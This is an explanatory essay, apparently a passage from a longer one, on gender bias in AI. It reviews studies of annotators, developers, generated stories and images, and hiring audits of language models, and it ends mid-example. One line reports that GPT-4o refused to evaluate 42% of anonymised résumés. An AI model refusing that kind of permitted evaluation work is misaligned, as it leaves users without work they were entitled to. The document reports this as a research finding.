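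Majority labels can also hide a minority's view. *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, therefore keeps every annotator's label so that others can study the disagreements. Balancing women and men wouldn't by itself make a group of annotators representative. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists language competence, cultural context and political attitudes among the other things that can affect labels.

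Labelling also has the least male workforce of any step. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), US data annotator jobs are split roughly evenly between women and men. Annotators' median pay is $51,000, compared with a median of $223,000 in listings for technical staff. These figures don't cover annotators in other countries, but if the even split is typical, a shortage of women among annotators can't explain much of the bias in labels. This conclusion doesn't extend to the people who write the annotators' instructions.

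A small gender difference could matter more when people rate answers for post-training. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of women and 45% of men prefer an answer that avoids a stereotype. If three quarters of the raters are men, 48.75% of all raters prefer it, but if half are men, 52.5% do. Direct preference optimization can exaggerate a majority preference, so it could teach opposite habits to models trained on these two groups' ratings. This reversal happens only when opinion is closely divided. If 70% of women and 60% of men preferred the answer, most raters would prefer it whatever the share of men.

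### Four hundred engineers, one task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the claim about developers directly in *Biased Programmers?*. They recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, 71% of them men, and asked each of them to write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application.

About four fifths of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. Of these students, 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The remaining engineers were freelancers with more experience. The data came from an international OECD survey that had given adults a standardised maths test, so the researchers knew the right answers.

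They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

1. The first group received biased training data, from which some kinds of people were missing in a realistic way.
2. The second received data without this problem.
3. The third received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for missing people.

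The first group's problem can arise from an employer's records, which contain performance reviews only for the people it hired. If it hired few women, and only those with outstanding qualifications, a program trained on the reviews has to predict, without any examples, how women with ordinary qualifications would have performed.

Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the engineers' financial or other performance incentives. Every program then made predictions for 20,000 people who weren't in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Some of the test cases were audit pairs that differed only in gender.

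Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with good data also spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the improvement from better data.

The inexpensive fixes, the reminder and the guide, had less effect. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias when engineers understood and applied it. Most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

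Cowgill and colleagues found "no evidence that female, minority and low-IAT engineers exhibit lower bias" in the programs they write. Low-IAT engineers are those who showed little bias on a psychological test that measures how readily people associate men with careers. A trade-press headline nonetheless presented white men as the worst at reducing AI bias.

The experiment found no evidence that men's and women's programs differed in bias, but a small difference may still exist. With about 116 women and 284 men, a simple comparison would usually detect a gap of 0.3 standard deviations or more, but could easily miss one of 0.1. If men's programs had been dramatically more biased, the experiment should have shown it. The task was also narrow. Engineers predicted test scores from a table of survey answers, which is different work from writing instructions for a chatbot, and the researchers caution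 that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

### Why averaging women's and men's predictions helped

The headline may have come from another result. Cowgill and colleagues found that prediction errors tended to be more alike between two men than between a man and a woman. Averaging men's and women's predictions therefore improved accuracy, even though women's programs were no less biased than men's.

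A small invented example shows why. Two men's programs each predict the scores of four people, and both make the same errors, in points above or below the true score:

- Each man's program: +6, −6, +6, −6
- A woman's program: +6, +6, −6, −6

Every program is wrong by six points every time, so they are equally accurate. Averaging the two men's predictions leaves the errors unchanged. Averaging one man's predictions with the woman's gives errors of +6, 0, 0 and −6, which cuts the average size of the error from six points to three.

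In practice the men's errors would be similar but not identical. If two programs' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. If the correlation were 0.8 for two men and 0.6 for a man and a woman, those fractions would be 0.9 and 0.8. The mixed pair's variance would then be 11% lower, a useful but modest reduction.

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the programs. If both programs learned from the training data to score every woman five points too low, their average will be too low by the same amount. Mixing genders can make a program more accurate without reducing its bias against women, so the result only weakly supports diverse teams as a way to correct outdated norms.

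The result also concerns averaging separate programs, whereas most teams write one program together. Team members might catch each other's mistakes and do better than an average, or the most senior person might settle every argument. Gender is also only one reason people make different errors. Two men who learned statistics in different departments might complement each other just as well.

### Attitudes and intentions

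If gender poorly predicts who will correct a bias, attitudes might predict it better. *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons, 2024) reports an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Each programmer read one of two narratives, assigned at random. In one, people direct technology and are responsible for its effects, while in the other, technology develops on its own and programmers have little influence. They then reported how far they intended to correct bias in AI systems.

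The researchers also measured how much each programmer favoured hierarchy and inequality between social groups. Programmers who scored low intended to correct bias whichever narrative they read. Among those who scored high, the narrative about responsibility significantly increased the intention to correct bias.

This result is encouraging for anyone designing a training course, because the people least inclined to act were the ones who responded. But people can state an intention in a survey without acting on it. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, where engineers had to write working programs, a reminder barely reduced bias, and most of those who received technical instructions didn't follow them. Even programmers who sincerely want to fix a bias may lack the data or skill to do it.

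Cowgill and colleagues compared engineers' implicit bias with the bias in their code and found no link. Four years later, Román Almánzar and colleagues still wrote that there was no empirical evidence on how individual programmers' traits influence such design decisions. The two studies measured different traits, so preference for hierarchy could still predict biased code, but stated intentions can't show whether it does. If it does, an employer would do better to look at attitudes and training than to use gender as a substitute for them.

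### Who sets the priorities

Supporters of more diverse teams can reasonably reply that the researchers in the coding experiment had already chosen the task, the data, the score to predict and the test. The engineers couldn't demand records on the missing people, question whether the employer needed such a program or hold back a release. A company's leaders decide these things. Since the training data mattered most, the person who chooses the data may have more influence over bias than the person who writes the code.

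In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that companies are deciding which tasks to automate, and how, largely without women. UN Women says that fewer women designers means products that ignore women's realities. The evidence so far on choosing tests and deciding on release comes from headcounts, which show that few women take part in those decisions but can't show that women would decide differently.

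The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 5,000 US adults, also found that both women and men said AI development represents men's needs and perspectives better than women's. Few respondents have probably seen AI being developed, so their impression may come partly from the news. The same study found that headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women.

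A woman in charge might not choose differently from a man, since she would face the same investors and deadlines and be just as tempted by the cheapest data. But Leavy argues that people are more likely to see a bias that can hurt them, which is a reason to think a woman would choose differently.

For a company that wants a less biased product next year, the evidence favours spending on better data first, but that doesn't settle whether it should hire more women. The typical US posting for an AI job lists a salary of about $177,000, against $80,000 for other jobs, according to WebWire, and shutting women out of those jobs would be unfair even if it had no effect on the software. Employers don't ask men to prove that they make products fairer before hiring them. If the case for hiring women depends on their making products fairer, one null result will seem to refute it.

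A better experiment would randomise whole teams instead of studying engineers one at a time. Each team would get an open brief, such as building a tool to rank job applicants, and a budget to spend on data, testing or extra features. Some teams would be all men, some mixed and some all women, with similar experience and pay. The researchers would record whether each team bought more representative data, checked its results by gender or delayed release after finding a problem. Outsiders would run a paired audit on the finished tools. Without the all-female teams, the researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement in mixed teams came from having women present or from having people who think differently.

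Such a study would have to be large. If 40% of all-male teams and 55% of mixed teams checked their results by gender, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 170 teams of each kind. With four people per team, that is 1,360 people, not counting all-female teams. The 400 engineers in the existing experiment would make only 100 teams, enough to detect a gap of about 27 percentage points.

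Even that wouldn't reproduce the pressures on an executive. Comparing companies before and after a woman takes charge of data or testing would come closer to doing so, but a company that appoints her may already have decided to take bias seriously. Researchers would learn more from a law that required companies above a certain size to appoint more women to senior posts. They could run the same audits on products from companies just above and just below the threshold, before and after the law took effect, and see whether the two groups' results diverged.

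## Audits of generated stories and images

Few outsiders can see a company's training data or observe its teams' decisions, but anyone can ask a chatbot for many stories and count the women in them. The counts vary widely. In studies from 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer than 2% of its animal characters female, while the image generator from the same family made women 94% of the people it depicted. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers asked for, and some from how they counted.

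### How a prompt audit works

A prompt audit needs a request that doesn't specify gender, such as one for a story about a plumber, and enough responses to tally. Chen and colleagues sent each model the same request 75 times for each of 106 occupations, which produced 7,950 stories per model. They started a new session every time so that one story couldn't influence the next.

Chen and colleagues used software that guesses a character's gender from their first name. It agreed with human labels in 98.8% of 3,000 stories. The researchers decided against pronouns because "she" may refer to someone else in the story, and because some characters narrate their own stories. Talking animals often have no name, so audits of animal stories have to use pronouns. Image audits typically use software that labels every face as a man or a woman, trained mostly on photographs of real people.

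Chance can also skew an audit, especially a small one. If a generator draws women and men equally often, a sample of 20 pictures can easily be off by 22 percentage points. The margin shrinks to 10 points with 100 pictures and to 2.5 points with 1,600.

Those margins apply only to repeated answers to the same prompt. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for 400 pictures of "a human being" and 400 of "someone". Men made up 99% of the first set and 28% of the second. An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have reported a precise figure and drawn the wrong conclusion about the generator.

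### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested what models do with a character who could be of any gender. The University of Washington researchers suspected that developers had corrected their models' stories about doctors and flight attendants but hadn't considered animals such as bears. They had six models finish a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as the river, and then arrives. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature setting, and ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 23,800 stories.

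The study follows *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), from the data-journalism site The Pudding. Melanie Walsh and the site's journalists read about 300 popular children's books and noted how each one referred to its animals. They also asked about 1,300 people to finish nearly the same story that the models later received. The last column of the table gives the female share of characters, excluding neutral ones.

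| Who wrote the story | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
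| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Popular children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording erases female characters. Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias when a character's gender is unclear, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

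Neutral wording can't fully explain the low share of female animals. If a model wrote like the people in the survey but replaced "he" and "she" with "it" at random, 25% of its gendered animals would be female. The actual share was 5%. The replacement wasn't entirely random, since the models made nearly all birds and most cats neutral, and people were more likely to make those animals female. But the share also dropped among dogs, which the models usually gendered. In people's stories, 22% of gendered dogs were female, compared with fewer than 1% in the models' stories. OLMo3, the most neutral model, came closest to the human share.

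The study's headline comparison is that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. But people wrote only about the river, and 2.8% of the animals in the models' river stories were female, so the ratio for river stories alone is closer to five. The people were also volunteers from The Pudding's readers, more of them women than men, and may not write like the general public.

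Outdated training data is unlikely to be why the models made 95% of animals male. Finkley and colleagues cite research that found female human characters becoming more common in children's books over the twentieth century, while female animals did not. Training on old or new books would therefore have roughly the same effect on a model's animals, and neither would produce such a high share of males. The models seem to be amplifying a bias that is still current. Changing the temperature made little difference, so the way the models sample words probably isn't responsible.

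The gender balance in GPT-4o's stories varied widely with the request. When Chen and colleagues asked for stories about people in named jobs, most of its main characters were women. In the animal stories, 93% of its gendered characters were male. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked it for simple stories that a child could understand, without specifying a job or an animal. About 72% of the gendered words in those stories, such as names and titles, were male.

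Masoudian and colleagues collected 148,082 stories from five models. When the request mentioned no personality traits, stories from four of the five models leaned male. When the request included traits that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of women, such as empathy, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell to 61%, still a majority. It rose to 76% when the traits were ones linked to men, such as assertiveness.

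These results would make sense if post-training had corrected the models' stories about jobs and had little effect elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't published what researchers would need to check this for GPT-4o. OLMo3 is an open model, so they could give the same animal stories to versions before and after post-training and see at which stage the female animals disappear.

### More women in the same order

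A hypothetical example shows how the newer models in the study by Chen and colleagues could write mostly female characters and still rank occupations by share of women in much the same order as people's stereotypes. Suppose people picture 90% of nurses, 70% of teachers, 40% of lawyers and 10% of carpenters as women. If post-training multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by six in every job, the shares become 98%, 93%, 80% and 40%. The share of women rises in every job and most lawyers are now women, but the order of the jobs stays the same.

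Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Several occupations that are balanced or slightly male in reality, including law, had mostly female main characters.

Audits of earlier models found cruder patterns. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and Dockum, 2023) tested four models with short, ambiguous sentences about workers. The models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fitted a gender stereotype. Their choices were closer to people's perceptions of each job than to official job statistics, and more skewed than either.

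UNESCO's 2024 study, as UNDP summarises it, found that language models linked women with words such as "home" and "children", and men with "business" and "career". The models often cast women as domestic servants, cooks or prostitutes, while men were more likely to be teachers, doctors or drivers. The study tested an earlier generation of models. Its results can't be combined with those of Chen and colleagues to show a trend, because the two studies used different prompts.

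### Repeating a test on newer models

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated a 2024 test on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They gave each model a sentence that a child might have written and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. In seventeen pairs of sentences, one sentence mentioned a stereotypically feminine interest, such as a doll, and the other a stereotypically masculine one, such as a Superman figure. Three more pairs stated the writer's gender, as a check.

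In 2024, three GPT models often attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to a girl, but much less often attributed stereotypically feminine ones to a boy. Two of the ten newer models showed the same pattern. Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype for 39% of the masculine sentences and 16% of the feminine ones, with non-binary answers counted as half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the three check pairs.

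Three models did the opposite. Qwen3.6 attributed a quarter of the feminine sentences to a boy and none of the masculine ones to a girl. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Flash showed nearly the same pattern. The other five models, including GPT-5.5, showed no clear difference.

The test measures only whether a model's exceptions to the stereotype are equally common for girls and boys, so a model that gave every doll to a girl and every Superman to a boy would get a perfect score. By this measure, a bias that researchers documented in OpenAI's models in 2024 was gone by 2026, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in. But GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about 90% of the time for both girls and boys.

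Bolzoni and Capraro's second task was a moral dilemma. They asked each model, 50 times per version, how far it agreed that abusing or torturing a woman, or a man, would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5's average answer about abuse was 1.0 for a woman and 6.1 for a man. Seven of the ten models rated harming a man as significantly more acceptable in at least one version, and none rated harming a woman as more acceptable. Of the other three, two always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7.

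The models therefore disagreed about the direction of bias only on the children's sentences. On the dilemmas, they all leaned the same way people do. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, an effect psychologists call moral chivalry. Chivalry is an old norm, so a bias that protects women can be as outdated as one that holds them back. However, a one-digit answer to a question about a nuclear apocalypse is weak evidence of how a model would treat anyone in an ordinary decision.

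### Asking a question and asking for a film

Kazemi and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about gender roles with the text the models write. As a human baseline, they used their four-country survey about 22 occupations and household tasks, with answers scored from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). They asked eight models the same question, including GPT-5.1, several general-purpose open models and three models adapted to Indian or African languages.

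When asked directly, the models were close to local opinion. For the five general-purpose models, the correlation with the survey averaged 0.81.

The researchers then asked the same models for a film, podcast, short video or other piece of media about a person of a given nationality, such as Indian or Kenyan, performing one of the roles. The requests did not mention gender. A male main character scored −2, a female one +2, and a group or an unclear character 0. The average score was 0.72 lower than for the direct questions (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10), equivalent to changing 18 of every 100 main characters from women to men.

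Across the roles, the average share of men given by the five general-purpose models was 44% when they were asked directly and 66% when they wrote media. The share changed most for cooks, rising from 16% to 79%. In film and television, men outnumber women by about three to one (75% men).

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the media they learned from. This is plausible because a model predicts the kind of text that a request resembles. A question about who usually cooks in Kenya resembles a survey or an article about households, and many such texts describe society fairly accurately. A request for a film resembles scripts and plot summaries, which have too many men. The same model could have learned both patterns, and the request would determine which one appears.

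One model's training supports this explanation. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose media shifted towards women (by 0.26, at the edge of statistical significance). Its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations in which most participants were pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying architecture but different training text, shifted towards men by 0.75.

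The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't examine the models' training data. Some of the shift may also come from the scoring. A model could answer a direct question with "most often women", which scored +1, but a story could only score −2, 0 or +2. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to the same three values, about three quarters of the shift remained.

The temperature was also only 0.3, which exaggerates whichever gender is already more likely. At that setting, a 60% chance of a male cook would produce about 79% male cooks. That could account for some of the extremes, but a model with a 16% chance of a male cook would have produced almost no male cooks. A stronger test of the media explanation would be to ask for kinds of writing in which men are less dominant, such as staff newsletters, and see whether the shift disappears.

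If the explanation is right, a storytelling model needs much more than current statistics. Newer film scripts would help only if they had more female characters. Kazemi and colleagues cite a recent study of films from several countries, which found that women made up 16% of the doctors and 6% of the professors portrayed. A model trained entirely on this year's films could still portray the workforce as much more male than it is.

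The size of the shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the request. When the researchers asked in English for media about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, with no such increase in Hausa. Grammar can't be the only reason, because the increase appeared both in Hindi, whose verbs mark gender, and in Yoruba, whose pronouns don't. Developers may have corrected their models mainly for English, but the study didn't test that.

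This may help explain why the characters here were male and the ones in the study by Chen and colleagues, whose requests were in English and named no country, were female. Kazemi and colleagues also point to differences in the roles and in how each team identified a character's gender.

### Why short tests miss what long texts contain

Many bias tests use single sentences because they are easy to score. A typical example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model has to identify who was overwhelmed, both in this sentence and in a version that replaces "he" with "she". It counts as biased if it makes more mistakes when the physician is a woman.

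*Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls these "trick tests" and compares three of them with three tasks in which models write longer texts. According to Kazemi and colleagues, the two kinds of results showed no correlation in English.

One reason is that the sentence already supplies a gender, whereas in a story the model has to choose one. A model could identify the overwhelmed physician correctly every time, for both "he" and "she", and so show no bias on these sentences, but still make every physician a man when it writes a hundred stories about them.

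Direct questions have a different weakness because they reveal what the researchers want to know. Post-training can teach a model to answer questions about gender carefully without changing the stories it writes. Developers may also have trained their models on the test itself. Kotek and Dockum wrote a new version of a well-known pronoun test in 2023 because the original was probably in the models' training data by then.

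Long texts also involve many choices that come before the main character's gender. A request for a Hindi film about a cook brings in a language, a country and a genre, and each can change the odds that the cook is a woman. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the shift that Kazemi and colleagues measured.

### Pictures of people at work

Audits of image generators became common in 2023, when Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were new. In one, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that requests for images of people in various occupations produced results closer to historical stereotypes than to the actual workforce. In another, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined generated images for 150 occupations and found that they showed mostly white men. Both teams studied models that developers have since replaced several times.

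Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion were less biased than older ones. They used four versions to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Women hold about half of these jobs on average, according to US figures, so pictures that matched the workforce would show about 50% men. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 each produced 77% men, the later SDXL produced 81% and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced 70%.

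Some of the pictures don't resemble any period in living memory. Only 17% of the teachers in version 2.1's pictures were women, and an old archive can't explain that, because women have been the majority of American schoolteachers since the nineteenth century. The results for scientists are more ambiguous. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists, depending on the version, compared with 48% of the workforce, but pictures of scientists from several decades ago might show a similar share.

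The comparison between versions is less reliable than the overall result. Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 × 512 pixels, but SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were built for larger pictures and may behave differently at that size. Gupta and Brown also report that the wording of a request affected newer versions more, but with only 20 pictures for each wording, chance alone would produce much of the variation they measured.

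They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which produced more women than most of the Stable Diffusion versions in four of five occupations. They had picked the five occupations on which Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, so almost any other generator would probably have looked better. The result also depends on the baseline. Women made up 30% of GPT-image-1's firefighters, far from an equal split but well above the actual 8%.

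Calling these results bias amplification requires comparing them with the captioned pictures used to train the image generator. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) explains why the obvious way to do this can exaggerate amplification. That method finds every training caption that contains "engineer" and compares the share of women in those pictures with the share in the generated ones.

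Suppose the training data has pictures of 700 male and 300 female engineers. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual, so 150 of the women's captions read "female engineer", while only 20 of the men's read "male engineer". The remaining captions, which just read "engineer", belong to 680 men and 150 women, so 82% are of men. A generator that reproduces this share exactly will draw men 82% of the time when someone asks for "an engineer". An auditor who compares that with the 70% in the full set will report that the generator amplified the bias by 12 percentage points, although it only matched the pictures captioned "engineer".

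Captions also tend to contain more detail than an auditor's request, and the added detail changes who appears in the picture. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a related effect: Midjourney drew a man 82% of the time when the request named one of 67 occupations, but 66% of the time when it described the work instead. The comparison used one picture per occupation and wording, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

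Other recent audits also found skews. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested four models, including DALL-E 3 and SDXL, on 30 professions and concluded that none was better than the others at drawing equal numbers of women and men. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared images from five generators with German employment statistics and found systematic biases. They also asked people to judge the images, and the standard bias scores agreed only partly with those judgements.

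The newest commercial models differ from one another far more than the versions of Stable Diffusion do. In January 2026, Balestrio generated 1,600 pictures with each of two models, using four wordings for an unspecified person. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures and 29.4% in GPT Image 1.5's. Combining the two sets gives 61.5% women, which would look like a mild skew in a report on AI images as a whole. The GPT figure also depends on the choice of wordings, since without "someone", men would make up 85% of its pictures instead of 71%.

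An image generator that draws mostly women may still reflect old ideas about them. Gemini mostly used young women to represent people in general, while GPT mostly used slightly older men. Software estimated the average age of the people at 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and classified about 96% of the people from each model as white. The age difference resembles the gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online photographs, although the software may also give women lower ages than human viewers would.

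### Telling the model to do better

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the request. Kazemi and colleagues tried three such instructions on all eight models: to provide "diverse and balanced representation across genders", not to default to a male main character, and to match the real demographics of the role in that country.

The request for balance and the warning about male characters led seven of the eight models to show more women than the survey's answers implied. In GPT-5.1's media, the correlation with local opinion fell from 0.45 without an instruction to −0.22 with the request for balance and −0.09 with the warning. The negative values mean that the model had begun to put women in roles that people associate with men, and men in roles associated with women. The request for realism avoided this excess but didn't reliably bring any model closer to the survey's answers.

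The overshoot is easier to understand given that the model writes each story with no record of the others. A story with one main character can't be gender-balanced, so the safest way to follow the instruction is to choose a woman. If the model does that in 100 stories, all 100 main characters are women, even though each story looks reasonable on its own.

Google ran into a similar problem in February 2024. It had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, and users found that it did so even when the results were historically inaccurate, such as a female pope and Black soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people and explained that it had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Tuning that improves pictures of "a doctor" can make pictures of particular people at a particular time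 inaccurate.

Image generators can fail to follow even an explicit request about gender roles. For an exhibition, UNDP tried to generate a family portrait in which the mother was a firefighter. Every picture showed the father as a firefighter, and at best the mother was one too. The generator showed a woman as the only firefighter only when the request left out the man. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed system, but it suggests that including other people in a scene can override the gender requested for a role.

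A more dependable method is to have software draw the gender at random from a chosen distribution and add it to each request before the model receives it. The *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* collection used a similar method, requesting one woman and one man from Midjourney for each of 64 occupations. A company could use equal shares or the latest workforce statistics, and could update the distribution every year without retraining the model. That would remove the lag in how often women and men appear. Someone would still have to choose the distribution, and historical figures would need an exception.

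Specifying a character's gender still leaves other details of the story to the model. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, examined generated children's stories in which the request specified the main character. Stories about girls contained 55% more appearance-related attributes than stories about boys.

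## Paired tests of decisions on hiring, pay and care

A model could write stories in which most engineers are women and still reject a woman who applies for an engineering job. Researchers test decisions like this with paired audits, usually by changing only the name on an application. If the decisions differ consistently, the cause is either gender or something else the name suggests, such as age or social class.

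Economists developed the method to study human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that résumés with typically White names got 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies.

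On average, human employers treat men and women almost equally. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) cites a review of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020 in which employers gave women about 4% more positive responses than men. Employers could still prefer men for some jobs and women for others, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an average. But a model that clearly preferred either gender would differ from recent employers as a whole.

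### Yes or no to a single applicant

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment by Kline and colleagues with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote applicant profiles with a name, an education and a work history. Each model received one advert and one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. The audit tested fourteen models for racial bias, with 24,024 pairs per model, and thirteen of them for gender bias, with 48,048 pairs per model.

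Only pairs in which the man and the woman got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The difference is 923 pairs, so its acceptance rate across all pairs was 1.92 percentage points higher for men. The table shows seven of the thirteen models.

| Model | Release | Accepted only the man | Accepted only the woman | Gap (percentage points) |
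|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1,873 | 1,886 | No clear gap |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1,738 | 1,684 | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 499 | 586 | 0.18 for women |

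GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two showed no clear gap. (The smallest of these gaps, Gemma's, stops being statistically significant after a correction for testing so many models.)

A gap of a few percentage points can make a large difference to applicants' chances. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% of applicants, so a gap of 5.80 percentage points means it accepted women about a quarter more often than men. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, and its much smaller gap means it rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

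Names also affected the answers of the models with no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,422 pairs, or 7% of the total, which is more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. These differences cancelled out, so neither gender lost out on average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

### Choosing between two applicants

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked them to pick the better candidate. It then repeated each test with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 showed a statistically significant preference for women. The same rate would result if the models picked the woman because of her gender in about one decision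 in seven and split the rest evenly between women and men.

When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the average difference between women and men was negligible, and no individual model's difference was statistically significant. *FAIRE* (2025) also reports small and mixed gender differences in résumé scores. A forced choice magnifies a slight preference because a model choosing between equally good CVs has to use something other than quality, often their order. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, so position mattered about twice as much as gender. An employer who asks a model to choose from a shortlist can therefore expect more bias than one who asks it for separate scores.

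Rozado found a preference for women in all 70 professions, though for carpenters it was too small to be statistically significant. The preference was stronger in professions where women already hold more of the jobs (a correlation of 0.48). Chen and colleagues found something similar in stories, where newer models wrote more women into nearly every job, but the order of jobs by share of women stayed much the same.

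Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, ran a similar test in Japanese. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names, for jobs as finance managers, secretaries, doctors and nurses. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names, with a similar advantage in all four jobs, and they also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan, so a model that had absorbed the country's business culture might have scored men higher, at least for the manager's job. The advantage for women was largest with GPT-4o and not statistically significant with Llama 3.3 70B.

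Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names closed the gap almost completely, but this was almost inevitable because the two versions were then identical. On a standard Japanese résumé, the photograph would usually still reveal the applicant's gender. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the applications in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

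### Better ratings, lower pay

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models separately how qualified an applicant was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer. They used 120 real résumés from 24 fields, with either typical women's and men's names or gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. The models, which include Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023 and early 2024.

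In the pooled results from the models, women were 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job, and they usually got higher ratings. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average.

The study's best-known figure is that women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. This was the largest gap in any field, and it came from one model, Mistral 7B, for consulting jobs, when it was instructed to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Across all fields, the gap was less than 3 cents.

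An example that takes one applicant through the three questions shows how these results can coexist. Suppose an accountant applies 100 times as Emily and 100 times as Jacob, always with the same résumé. The figures are invented, but the hiring and pay gaps are close to the study's averages.

1. **Qualification:** the model rates Emily at 7.6 on average and Jacob at 7.5.
2. **Hiring:** it hires Emily 80 times and Jacob 70 times.
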